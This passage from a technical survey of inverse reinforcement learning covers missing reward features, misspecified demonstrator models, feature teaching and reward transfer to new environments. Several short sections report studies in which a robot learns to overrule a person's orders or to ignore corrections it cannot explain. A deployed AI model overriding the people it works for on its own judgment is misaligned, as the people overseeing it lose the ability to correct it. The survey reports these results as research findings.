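where Φ_old and Φ_new are the feature totals before and after the push, α is a step size, and p is the probability that the robot's features explain the push. The standard method always uses p = 1. To estimate p, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from 12 people whom they had told which feature to correct. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had that feature (p-value 0.0017). But pushes about missing features also changed the robot's known features noticeably, so the standard method would have learned something false from them.

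In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in two of the four tasks. Estimating β brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than the standard method did when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two methods did equally well when it was present.

Participants also reported less unintended learning. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0046, but the test statistic and degrees of freedom printed beside it correspond to about 0.02. Participants did not report that the robot completed or understood the task better. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle still hasn't learned about the angle.

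When a robot and a person share a task, such as moving an object together, Bobu and colleagues suggest that if β is low, the robot should stop and ask. When the robot does the task itself and a person nearby occasionally corrects it, they suggest that it may ignore a correction it can't explain. This keeps the robot from learning something false, but it also throws away the evidence that a feature is missing.

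### Orders that no weights explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In each round, the person orders one of ten actions. The robot uses all the orders so far to infer how much weight the person gives each feature, then takes whichever action looks best. With the right features, it eventually gets more reward than a robot that always obeys, because it learns to overrule the mistakes.

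A robot that is missing features obeys less often than it should, and it can get less reward than one that always obeys. If it has superfluous features instead, it obeys more often than it would with the right ones, but it eventually gains as much as possible from overruling mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that too many features are far better than too few.

Their three-step test for missing features relies on a property of maximum-likelihood learners. After a single order, such a learner obeys whenever some feature weights would make the ordered action the best one.

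1. Obey the first ten orders.
2. For each one, check whether a robot that had seen only that order would have obeyed it.
3. If the share of orders that pass is well below 1, keep obeying. Otherwise, start acting on the inferred weights.

In simulations, this robot earned more than one without the test when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

The test can't detect the missing feature when a robot has nine of the person's ten features, because with nine features each of ten randomly generated actions is best under some weights, so every order passes. If the robot had only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature could be best, so eight of the ten possible orders would expose a problem.

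### Rival explanations of a poor fit

All these methods treat a poor fit as a sign of missing features, but the learner may instead be wrong about the demonstrator. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell the two apart.

Steinhardt and Evans give several examples of behaviour that a learner could misinterpret. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner that records their keyboard use may infer that they enjoy resetting them.

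A test based on β would also give the wrong result for their procrastinator, Alice. The learner that attributed all her choices to noise would estimate her rationality as low and trigger the missing-feature warning. But Alice's reward is simple, and the learner's mistake is about how she weighs the present against the future.

An ordinary error in the discount factor can have the same effect. Suppose a driver values each minute saved at 4, discounts by γ = 0.5 per step, and chooses by a softmax with β = 1. The driver can save one minute now or wait and save three.

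| Delay before the three minutes | Driver's log-odds of waiting | Learner's prediction with γ = 0.9 | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 4(0.25 × 3 − 1) = −1 | u(0.81 × 3 − 1) = 1.43u | −0.70 |
| One step | 4(0.5 × 3 − 1) = 2 | u(0.9 × 3 − 1) = 1.7u | 1.18 |

No weight fits both choices, even though the learner has the right feature. Adding a feature for long delays would make the fit perfect but hide the real mistake.

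### Preferences and irrationality

To avoid such mistakes, a learner could try to infer how the demonstrator chooses as well as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough for this. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

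Their first theorem states that every reward is compatible with every policy π. The proof pairs the reward with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. The other sources of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning mostly shrink when the learner sees more environments, but this one need not, because the planner can account for whatever the person does in each of them. Without further assumptions, any policy the learner follows has at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward.

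One could argue for preferring simple explanations, because a planner that ignores the reward seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They give three pairs that fit any policy.

- The reward is zero, and the planner always outputs π.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
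- The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

Each pair needs little more code than π itself. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to produce π, so these three are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account of human preferences and biases would be longer. Reversing both the preferences and the planning in that account, so that the person wants the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible, gives the same behaviour at almost the same length. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language that favours the realistic account.

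A poor fit is evidence of missing features only if we have already assumed something about how the demonstrator chooses. This is because any learner can express the zero reward, and with the right planner the zero reward explains any behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary assumptions normative, because observation can't supply them. They note that people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, which suggests that people share some of these assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans's learner relies on one, because the procrastination it allows for is specified in advance. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data in a separate step instead, but Skalse and Abate report that this met significant practical difficulties. A simpler option is for a cooperative teacher to tell the learner which demonstrations were careful and which were mistakes.

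### Which errors about the demonstrator are harmless

Some wrong assumptions do no damage. Milli and colleagues prove that a maximum-likelihood learner with the wrong noise level takes the same actions as one with the right level, because the error only rescales its weights. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless for each standard model. The weaker of their two criteria requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

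| Learner's model | Harmless errors, weaker standard | Harmless errors, stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None, since even a correct model fails |
| Boltzmann | Any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | Wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Wrong size of the bonus for randomness only |

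The Boltzmann model has the loosest requirements. A driver's mistakes need not follow a particular formula, as long as the best action is always the most common one. Alice breaks this condition because she waits on days when she should work.

A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can make any of these models fail both standards. This is because a learner with discount factor γ₁ can't detect potential shaping, an added reward of γ₁h(s′) − h(s). If the true discount factor is γ₂, this addition no longer cancels and leaves a reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)h(s′) for reaching states where h is high. Since h can be any function of the state, any policy could turn out to be the best one. Skalse and Abate expect small errors to have small effects but do not prove it.

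A wrong discount factor matters less for a policy-matching teacher. If the learner fits the demonstrator's policy exactly and plans with the same wrong factor, it still reproduces the policy, and the error appears only when the environment changes.

The positive results still hold when the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of features. This restriction can even make a harmful error harmless. For example, if only one transition earns a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. But these results assume that the true reward belongs to the restricted set and that the learner's model can produce the observed policy. Missing features violate the first assumption and usually the second, so the learner's teacher can't use the theorems to determine which errors are safe.

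### An order for the checks

An observer who doesn't know the true reward can run the following checks. The order matters because adding features too early can hide a mistaken assumption about the demonstrator.

1. **Count.** Compare the number of weights with the number of action probabilities that the demonstrations determine, leaving out states that the demonstrator rarely visited. If there are at least as many weights, a good fit justifies no conclusion. Collect demonstrations in more states before going on.
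2. **Measure the fit.** Compare predicted and observed action frequencies in each state, including some demonstrations that the learner did not use for fitting. If they agree within sampling error, the learner can act in situations like those demonstrated, but the result does not justify using its reward elsewhere.
3. **Vary the model of the demonstrator.** If the fit is poor, try other discount factors, noise models and transition probabilities, and ask what the demonstrator knew. Count each adjustable quantity as another weight. If one change also repairs the fit on unused demonstrations, adopt it provisionally and leave the features alone.
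4. **Change one circumstance.** If several explanations remain, find a situation where they predict different behaviour. A driver who avoids the school shortcut may not know about it, so describe it and watch again. If the driver still avoids it on school days but takes it during the holidays, the school is a better explanation than the cobbles.
5. **Treat what remains as a missing feature.** If the misfit persists and occurs mainly where some unrecorded circumstance is present, that circumstance is the first candidate for a new feature. Until someone adds it, the learner should follow direct orders or ask, and should not change its weights in response to behaviour that it can't explain.

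## Adding features or a richer reward model

When the checks point to a missing feature, the teacher can give it to the learner directly, the learner can try to build it from the data it already records, or a person can show the learner what the feature means. Each repair also gives the learner more weights to infer, so the old demonstrations may no longer be enough.

### Teaching one feature at a time

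Haug and colleagues propose an algorithm, TRGREEDY, for a teacher who knows the true weights w\* and the learner's worldview matrix A. The teacher has a fixed list of teachable features, each a vector f. Once the teacher has taught a feature, the learner sees f·φ(s) in every state s. Teaching a feature could mean installing a sensor on a car or pointing out a quantity that a human learner had overlooked. The algorithm runs in rounds of four steps each.

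1. For each feature f on the list, append f to A as a new row and compute the teaching risk of the larger matrix.
2. Teach the feature that gives the lowest risk.
3. Demonstrate the teacher's policy, which the learner now sees through the larger set of features.
4. Let the learner train a policy that matches those feature expectations, for example with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and start the next round.

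A new row can never raise the risk, because it removes from the kernel every direction v for which f·v is not zero. Haug and colleagues recompute the risk with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the kernel of a matrix. An equivalent formula uses the hidden part p of the true weights and the part f′ of the new feature that lies in the old kernel:

new ρ² = ρ² − (p·f′)² / ‖f′‖².

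The best feature to teach is therefore the one whose f′ lies closest to the line through p. If f′ is zero, the learner could already work out the feature, so teaching it changes nothing.

The driver cares about keeping a safe distance, staying on the road and using the right lane, with weights (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The learner has only the distance feature, so the hidden part is p = (0, 2/3, 1/3) and the teaching risk is 0.745. The teacher can install any of three sensors.

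| Feature taught | Row added | Reduction in ρ² | New teaching risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on the road | (0, 1, 0) | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| Right lane | (0, 0, 1) | 0.111 | 0.667 |
| Sum of the two | (0, 1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.236 |

TRGREEDY picks the sum sensor. If the learner then matches its features exactly, Theorem 1 limits the loss to 4.1, down from 12.9. Adding either of the other sensors in the second round would then reduce the risk to zero.

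A teacher who could teach the feature f = w\* would immediately reduce the risk to zero, whatever features the learner started with. Haug and colleagues rule this out by assumption, because it amounts to telling the learner the true reward. The assumption is reasonable because sensors are limited and cost money, no sensor directly measures something like good driving, and a human learner needs features that are simple combinations of things they can observe.

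Choosing features one at a time can produce a worse set than choosing them together. Suppose a learner has no features, and the driver cares equally about distance and the road but not about the lane. The teacher can teach distance, the road, or a sensor that reports their sum plus half of the right-lane feature. TRGREEDY picks the sensor, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.33, while distance or the road alone would lower it only to 0.71. After a second feature is added, the risk is still 0.32, but teaching distance and the road instead would have lowered it to zero.

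The algorithm also ignores σ(A), which is small when the learner detects some differences only weakly. Suppose the learner in the driving example observes only the distance feature, and the only other sensor reports distance plus a hundredth of the right-lane feature. Teaching the learner this sensor's reading lowers the risk from 0.745 to 0.667, just as teaching the right-lane feature would, but σ(A) falls from 1 to 0.007. If the learner's mismatch is more than about 0.01, Theorem 1's bound on the loss is larger than before.

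### How well TRGREEDY chooses

Haug and colleagues first looked at which features TRGREEDY picks. They used a 10-by-10 grid divided into 25 blocks. A few blocks had high rewards, a few were obstacles with negative rewards, and the rest had rewards near zero. In 100 runs, each starting the learner with five random features, the first feature TRGREEDY picked was usually for a high-reward block or an obstacle.

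They then compared three ways of choosing features on 100 random 20-by-20 grids, with γ = 0.9. Each grid had 100 true features and a random list of 70 teachable ones. They scored each learner from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best.

| Choice of feature | What the teacher must know | Performance | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The list of teachable features | Worst | Negligible for the choice itself |
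| TRGREEDY | The true weights and the kernel of A | Significantly better than random | Low |
| Best simulated performance | All of that, the environment and the learner's algorithm | Slightly better than TRGREEDY | Very high |

The third teacher is slow because each time it picks a feature to teach, it trains a simulated learner for every feature it has not yet taught. Teaching all 70 features would take 70 + 69 + … + 1 = 2,485 training runs, while TRGREEDY needs the same number of small matrix calculations. Also, if the teacher knows only that the learner matches feature expectations, the real learner may choose a much worse policy than the simulated one, because both policies can have the same expectations for the learner's features.

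These results support using TRGREEDY in place of simulation to reduce computation. However, they come from grids where every true feature marks one block, and from a teacher who knows the reward exactly.

### Building features from demonstrations

If the teacher can't name the missing feature, the learner can search for one. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents a method that takes a large collection of simple component features and combines them with logical "and". According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method starts with no reward features and alternates between finding a reward consistent with the demonstrations and fitting a small regression tree to that reward. The tree splits the states by one component feature after another, and its branches become the new reward features.

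This is the right fix for the driver who objects to speed only on wet roads. A tree that splits on "wet" and then on "fast" has a branch for when both are true, which supplies the missing product of the two features. But the method needs "wet" and "fast" among its components. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* says the method works well with discrete states but is not suited to continuous ones.

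In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the tree with a smooth function. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel sets how similar the function's values at two points are likely to be. For states with feature vectors x and y, their basic kernel is

k(x, y) = b exp(−½ Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²),

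where b sets the overall scale and cᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If cᵢ is zero, two states that differ only in feature i must have the same reward. The learner chooses the rewards and the relevances together, to maximise the probability of the demonstrations plus a term that favours simple functions (both as logarithms). It therefore tends to ignore features that do not help explain the behaviour.

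Levine and colleagues tested this on 32-by-32 grids with coloured objects. Cells within three steps of the first colour had a positive reward if they were also within two steps of the second colour, and a negative reward otherwise. No weighted sum of distances can express this. With 16 or more demonstrated paths of eight steps each, the learned rewards led to policies as good as those from the true reward, and they also worked well when the objects moved. Linear maximum-entropy learners and the tree method did worse throughout. Levine and colleagues suggest that the tree method did worse because it assumes optimal demonstrations, and these were noisy. In their driving simulator test, which used human demonstrations, the new method correctly penalised speeding near police cars, while the older methods did not capture this combination accurately.

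In all of these tests, the learner's features included the relevant distances. Even a flexible function of the features must give the same reward to two states with identical features. A flexible reward can also hide the fact that a feature is missing. In the previous section, no single weight on minutes saved could fit the driver who took 75% of the one-minute shortcuts and 20% of the ten-minute shortcuts past the school. If the reward can be any function of minutes, it can fit both rates exactly by assigning 1.10 to saving one minute and −1.39 to saving ten. This removes the poor fit that would have exposed the missing feature. The learner then predicts that the driver will refuse most ten-minute shortcuts, including those that pass no school.

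### Starting from the policy instead of a feature list

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), did without the list of components. Their method relies on the fact that a small change to an optimal policy's parameters has no first-order effect on its return.

1. Copy the demonstrations to get a policy π with adjustable parameters.
2. Find every function Q(s, a) for which Σ d(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s, a) = 0, where d(s, a) is the policy's occupancy of state s and action a, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters.
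3. Turn these functions into reward features by subtracting from each its average over the policy's actions in every state.
4. Among the weighted sums of these features, choose the reward that most penalises departures from the demonstrated policy.

Step 4 is necessary because the derivative can be zero at the worst nearby policy as well as at the best. Steps 2 and 3 don't require a model of the environment, and the method never has to solve for an optimal policy.

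Metelli and colleagues also prove that, with n states, even the most flexible policy model leaves at least n dimensions of functions that pass step 2, which agrees with the earlier results on potential shaping. A simpler policy model leaves more, but they expect the resulting reward to generalise better because it has less detail to explain. Since the method builds its features to fit the demonstrated policy, a good fit to that policy doesn't show that the features describe what the demonstrator cares about.

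Two papers return to short lists of readable features for continuous tasks. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with polynomials of the state variables and keep those whose values correlate with the trajectory's probability. Matching the averages of x and x², for example, matches the mean and variance of x. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) builds a small set of nonlinear features using only the states in expert trajectories.

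### What deep reward models changed

Deep reward models largely replaced these constructions in the 2010s. They feed the raw state into a neural network, which learns the features and the reward together. An engineer no longer has to guess which combinations matter, and a network can learn features that would be hard to write down.

The network still can't use anything the raw state omits, and its flexibility makes the demonstrations more ambiguous. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* gives the example of a person who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. From this demonstration, a robot could also conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. Deep methods remove much of the work of designing features, but they need large and varied sets of demonstrations to reduce this ambiguity, and their rewards can fail in states far from the demonstrated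 ones.

### Having a person show the feature

A person who knows which feature the robot is missing can teach that feature separately. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced feature traces to do this. A trace is a sequence of states along which the feature's value steadily falls. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves the hand away until the distance feels comfortable. By default, the method assumes that the value starts near 1 and ends near 0.

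People would have to label a large number of states with exact values, and their labels would be unreliable. A trace only needs its states to be in the right order, and every pair of states along it provides a comparison, so a trace of 20 states gives 190 comparisons. The robot trains a network on these comparisons and adds the network to its features.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* describes two uses of feature learning. If the robot has some features but they can't explain a person's correction, it asks the person for traces of the missing feature, then updates its reward. The person can presumably provide them, because they know why they corrected the robot. If the robot has no features, the person teaches each one separately and then demonstrates the task.

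With a real robot arm, the learned features closely resembled the intended ones. In an online study with a simulated arm, non-experts also taught useful features. When the robot already knew some features, adding the missing one produced a reward that generalised better than a deep network's. When people taught everything from scratch, the method usually beat the network, but the results were less clear with noisy features taught by non-experts.

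The quality of a feature depends on where the person draws the traces. Someone who wants to teach closeness to a school might start every trace on the same cobbled street and end it on asphalt. The robot could then learn to detect cobbles instead. Traces from several schools would prevent this. Some features, such as slowing down near objects, are harder to show than others.

### Missing and undetermined features

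A robot can have the right feature and still not know its weight. This calls for a different repair.

| | Missing feature | Undetermined weight |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The learner records minutes saved but not schools | The learner records schools and cobbles, but the only school it has seen is on a cobbled road |
| Typical sign | No weights fit the behaviour | Many weights fit equally well |
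| Repair | Give the learner the feature | Show or ask more about features it already has |

Two papers from 2026 address undetermined weights. Both assume the robot starts with a complete list of candidate features, so neither can find a feature missing from it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026) starts from the fact that people can't attend to everything at once. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may carry it past a laptop at varying distances, even though they care about the distance. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or just wasn't paying attention to it, so it asks them.

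1. For each feature, measure how much its total varies between demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrators who attended to the feature and others who ignored it. High variation suggests that the person was not attending to it.
3. Work out which set of neglected features best explains all the measurements.
4. Name those features to the person and ask for new demonstrations that take them into account.
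5. Fit the weights to all the demonstrations, relying on the new ones for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

The number of possible feature sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. In tests with eight features, four of them irrelevant, a language model therefore removed those that a typical person would not consider necessary. The model was told to leave out doubtful cases, so the robot might never ask about an unusual preference. The variance test can also mislead when the setting keeps a feature nearly constant, because the person then appears to have controlled that feature carefully.

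In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations and received up to five more. Naming the neglected features generally led to better rewards than asking about random ones. In a study with a real arm, 12 people gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions. The researchers always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanations but not the detection of neglected features. The scale runs from the worst to the best true reward among the test trajectories.

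| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The difference is statistically significant, but most of it comes from step 5. When the researchers fitted the explained demonstrations without the special weighting, the average change was −0.017. When they used the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The weighting is easiest to justify after an explanation, because only an explanation gives good reason to assume that the person attended to the named feature. Explanations did not significantly reduce reported effort. Five people preferred explanations, and five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour.

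*Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, argues against asking for more demonstrations, since the person has already struggled to give them. Its robot instead shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. Before the first question, the robot keeps its beliefs about well-demonstrated features, discards those about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of the uncertainty is now about neglected features, the two trajectories tend to differ in those.

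The researchers simulated 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. Compared with the standard method, the revised beliefs improved the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one scene. Telling the person which feature to consider could help at first and then hurt. With one neglected feature, the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined. If people judge only the distance to a laptop, for example, their answers give no information about how to balance that distance against keeping the cup upright.

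In a study, 12 people each answered ten questions per task on two tasks, under all four combinations of with or without revised beliefs and with or without explanations. Both changes significantly improved the reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload. The robot was given the correct division of features into well-demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant, so these results are for a perfect diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis can make the robot discard good information about a feature it already understood.

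People who answered questions reported much less physical effort than those who had moved the arm in the May study (3.8 versus 31.7 on a standard scale). Total workload did not differ significantly. Both comparisons are between separate groups of people.

### The cost of another weight

Adding a feature never removes a reward that the learner could already express, because the new weight can be zero. It usually adds rewards that fit the old demonstrations equally well. For the driver's 100 trips in the previous section, only a weight of 1.10 on minutes and −12.4 on the school fit. After the learner gains a feature for cobbles, any weights (1.10, a, −12.4 − a) on minutes, the school and cobbles fit, because the two kinds of trip give two equations for three weights.

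These weights give different predictions for a cobbled ten-minute shortcut with no school. The driver will take it almost every time if only the school matters to them, but about 20% of the time if only the cobbles do.

New demonstrations should therefore vary the new feature separately from the old ones. If the demonstrator is always optimal, the teacher should also rerun the set-cover algorithm with the enlarged feature set, since inequalities that were redundant may now be needed. Milli and colleagues found that extra features are usually safer than missing ones, but this holds only if the learner sees enough demonstrations to determine the extra features' weights.

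### When to stop

A teacher who knows the true reward should not wait for the teaching risk to reach zero. In the five-cell corridor, the learner has a feature only for the centre cell, and the teaching risk is 1. Adding a feature for one other cell lowers the risk only to 0.775 for an end cell or 0.949 for an inner one, but the linear-programming test then gives a positive margin whichever cell is added. With a feature for the right-hand end, for example, a positive weight on that cell is enough to produce the optimal policy. Bringing the risk to zero would require features for all four other cells.

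A policy-matching teacher should therefore repeat that test after each new feature and stop when the margin covers the learner's likely mismatch. If no feature the teacher can feasibly add gives a positive margin, it can stop when the limit in Theorem 1 falls below an acceptable loss. That limit is safe but often far too high, so a teacher that relies on it alone may add features the learner doesn't need.

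An observer who doesn't know the true reward needs a way to measure how well a candidate reward fits the demonstrations. Instead of classifying candidates as consistent or inconsistent, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, score each one by how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return under that reward. A smaller shortfall means the reward is more compatible.

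The driver always takes the one-minute shortcut and never passes the school. If the learner assumes that the driver likes saving time, the driver saves 0.9 minutes per trip out of a possible 1.9, a shortfall of 53% of the range. If it assumes that the driver dislikes saving time, the shortfall is 47%. Adding a feature for the school removes the shortfall. These figures are divided by the range because otherwise a reward close to zero would always appear to fit.

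To decide whether to keep a feature, the observer can fit the reward with and without it, then compare how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimal return under each fitted reward. This comparison should use held-out demonstrations, including some where the new feature varies independently of the others. The observer should keep the feature if it reduces the shortfall by more than chance would explain, and stop adding features when no remaining candidate does so. The shortfall need not reach zero, since a soft-optimal demonstrator falls short even under the true reward. For such a demonstrator, how well each fitted reward predicts action frequencies is a better guide.

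## Reusing the learned reward in a new environment

A learner can imitate its teacher perfectly and still learn a reward that fails in a new environment. If two features always change together during teaching, the learner may credit one with the effect of the other. This mistake does no harm until the learner reaches an environment where the features no longer change together.

### A perfect fit that reverses

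As a worked example, suppose a driver chooses between three roads, each with a speed score x and a quietness score z, and the true reward is x + 2z. The learner sees only x. In the town where the driver demonstrates, faster roads are louder, with z = −x. In a second town, every road has the same quiet surface, so z = 0.

| Road | x | True reward, first town | True reward, second town | Learner's reward |
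|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side road | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Main road | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the first town, z = −x, so the true reward x + 2z equals −x, and a learner with a weight of −1 on speed gives every road its true reward. If the driver is soft-optimal with β = 1, the learner exactly reproduces the driver's choice probabilities of 51%, 31% and 19%. The learner also passes the checks from earlier sections. The good fit is not automatic, because the learner has only one weight to fit two free probabilities, and the fit also holds on unused demonstrations from the same town. The linear program for teachability gives a positive margin of 1/3.

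In the second town, the true reward rises with x, but the learner still minimises x. It therefore takes the back street, which is the worst road, and earns 1 less per trip than it would on the best road. More demonstrations in the first town would only have increased its confidence in the wrong weight.

### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians know this error as omitted-variable bias. Suppose that quietness in the first town follows z = a + cx, where the slope c can be any number. The true reward is then

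x + 2z = (1 + 2c)x + 2a.

The constant 2a does not affect any choice, so the learner infers a weight of 1 + 2c. The 1 is the true value of speed, and 2c is the value of the quietness that comes with it. In general, the learner infers a weight for the visible feature equal to that feature's true weight plus c times the hidden feature's true weight.

| Slope c in the first town | Inferred weight on speed | Choice in the second town |
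|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Main road |
| 0 | 1 | Main road |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | Main road |
| −0.5 | 0 | Any |
| −1 | −1 | Back street |

The learner can choose the correct road even when its weight is wrong. With c = −0.4, it undervalues speed by a factor of five but still takes the main road in the second town. If that town also charged tolls, and the learner had the right weight for them, it would refuse most tolls that the driver would pay to save time.

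Real correlations are rarely exact. If quietness also varies independently of speed, it affects the driver's choices in ways the learner can't explain, and the poor fit makes the error easier to notice than it would be with a perfect correlation. The formula is then only approximate for a learner that fits choices, because the unexplained variation also pulls its weights towards zero.

### Differences that training never produced

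In the first town, any two roads differ by a multiple of (1, −1) in the true features (x, z). The true weights are (1, 2), and the learner's reward corresponds to weights of (−1, 0). The error is the difference, (2, 2), and

(2, 2)·(1, −1) = 0.

No choice in the first town could have revealed the error. In the second town, roads differ by multiples of (1, 0), and the error changes the difference in reward between them because (2, 2)·(1, 0) = 2. A learned reward is safe to reuse if its error is perpendicular to every difference in feature expectations that policies can produce in the new environment.

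Restricting teaching risk to producible differences can therefore mislead a teacher who checks one environment at a time. The restricted risk is zero in the first town and also zero in the second, where a weight of +1 on speed would be correct. If the teacher includes the differences from both towns, it rises to 0.894, because no single weight is right in both. Similarly, the linear program is feasible in each town separately but infeasible when one weight has to satisfy the comparisons from both. A teacher who intends the reward for several environments should run both calculations on all of them together.

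In the first town, a learner that sees both x and z is no better off than one that sees only speed, because weights of (1, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) all fit the driver's choices equally well. The extra feature helps once the learner also watches the driver in the second town, since only (1, 2) fits both sets of choices. For the learner that sees only speed, the second set of demonstrations contradicts the first.

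### Harmless changes that stop being harmless

A learned reward can fail in a new environment even if the learner's features can express the true reward. Potential shaping can cause this when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Skalse and Abate describe a second cause, which arises when the reward depends on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Reward can then be moved between the possible next states without affecting behaviour, as long as the average reward for each state and action stays the same.

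Suppose a turning leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward function that gives 1 for either destination has the same average as one that gives 3 for A and −1 for B, so we can't distinguish the two reward functions from the demonstrations. If roadworks then send every car to B, the turning is worth 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

If every action's transition probabilities change, then for any behaviour in the new environment, some reward fits the demonstrations perfectly and makes that behaviour optimal. For each action, the average reward under the old probabilities can be held at its true value while the average under the new ones is set to any value. These two conditions are linear equations in the rewards for the next states, and they always have a solution if the two sets of probabilities differ.

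Skalse and Abate prove that a soft-optimal policy, in either the Boltzmann or the maximal causal entropy model, determines the reward up to shaping and this redistribution. Neither transformation changes how the reward ranks policies in the training environment. Skalse and Abate obtain no similar guarantee when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

They also define a distance between rewards, which a teacher who knows the true reward could use. To compute it, the teacher removes the harmless changes from both rewards, scales what remains of each to length 1, and halves the distance between the results. The largest possible loss from following one reward instead of the other, as a share of the range of returns, lies between two fixed multiples of this distance. But the distance depends on the environment, because the environment determines which changes are harmless.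 The distance between the driver's reward and the learner's is 0 in the first town and 1, the maximum, in the second.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

A learner may have to act in a new environment without any further demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways of using the consistent reward set. The optimistic way is to pick any reward from the set and treat it as the true reward. The cautious way is to choose the policy whose largest loss over the set is smallest, but this policy is generally hard to compute. They prefer to minimise the average loss over the set.

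As with a Bayesian learner, minimising the average loss only requires planning with the average reward, or centroid. The consistent set is unbounded, so the average needs a rule for weighting the rewards. A common choice gives equal weight to all rewards with values between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies before any demonstration. Suppose a walker can stop at one café or continue, without penalty, to a street with two more. If each café's reward is equally likely to be anything in the range, the first café is best only a third of the time, so the rule favours continuing. Lazzati and Metelli instead weight the rewards so that every policy is equally likely in advance, and derive formulas for the resulting centroids.

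A centroid is a reasonable guess, but it can be completely wrong. Suppose the driver always chose the back street in the first town, and the learner is the one that sees both speed and quietness. The weights (a, b) consistent with this behavior are those with a ≤ b. If all weights between −1 and 1 count equally, the consistent ones form a triangle with its centroid at (−1/3, 1/3), so the learner takes the back street in the second town. That choice is right for three quarters of the triangle, but the true weights lie in the remaining quarter, so the learner loses the full amount. The cautious method would choose between the back street and the main road at random and lose half as much on average.

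No selection rule can help the learner whose only feature is speed. Its consistent set contains only weights of zero or less, and in the second town every negative weight leads it to choose the back street.

### Corrections from one task to the next

If the teacher stays available, the learner can start working in new environments and learn from its mistakes. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the reward in each task into two parts. One part is specific to the task and known to the learner, such as a reward for parallel parking. The learner has to infer the other part, which is the person's general preferences, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

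If the learner can choose the tasks, it can measure these preferences much as Amin and Singh proposed, but with known bonuses and penalties instead of gambles. In each task, the learner observes whether the person stays in each state or leaves for one with reward zero, which halves the remaining range of possible rewards for every state. For rewards between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough for an accuracy of 0.01, however many states there are.

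Usually the learner cannot choose its tasks. It then proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains all the weights still possible, and works as follows.

1. Plan with the weights at the centre of the ellipsoid.
2. After a mistake, discard the half of the ellipsoid in which the person's policy looks worse, relative to the centre, than the learner's.
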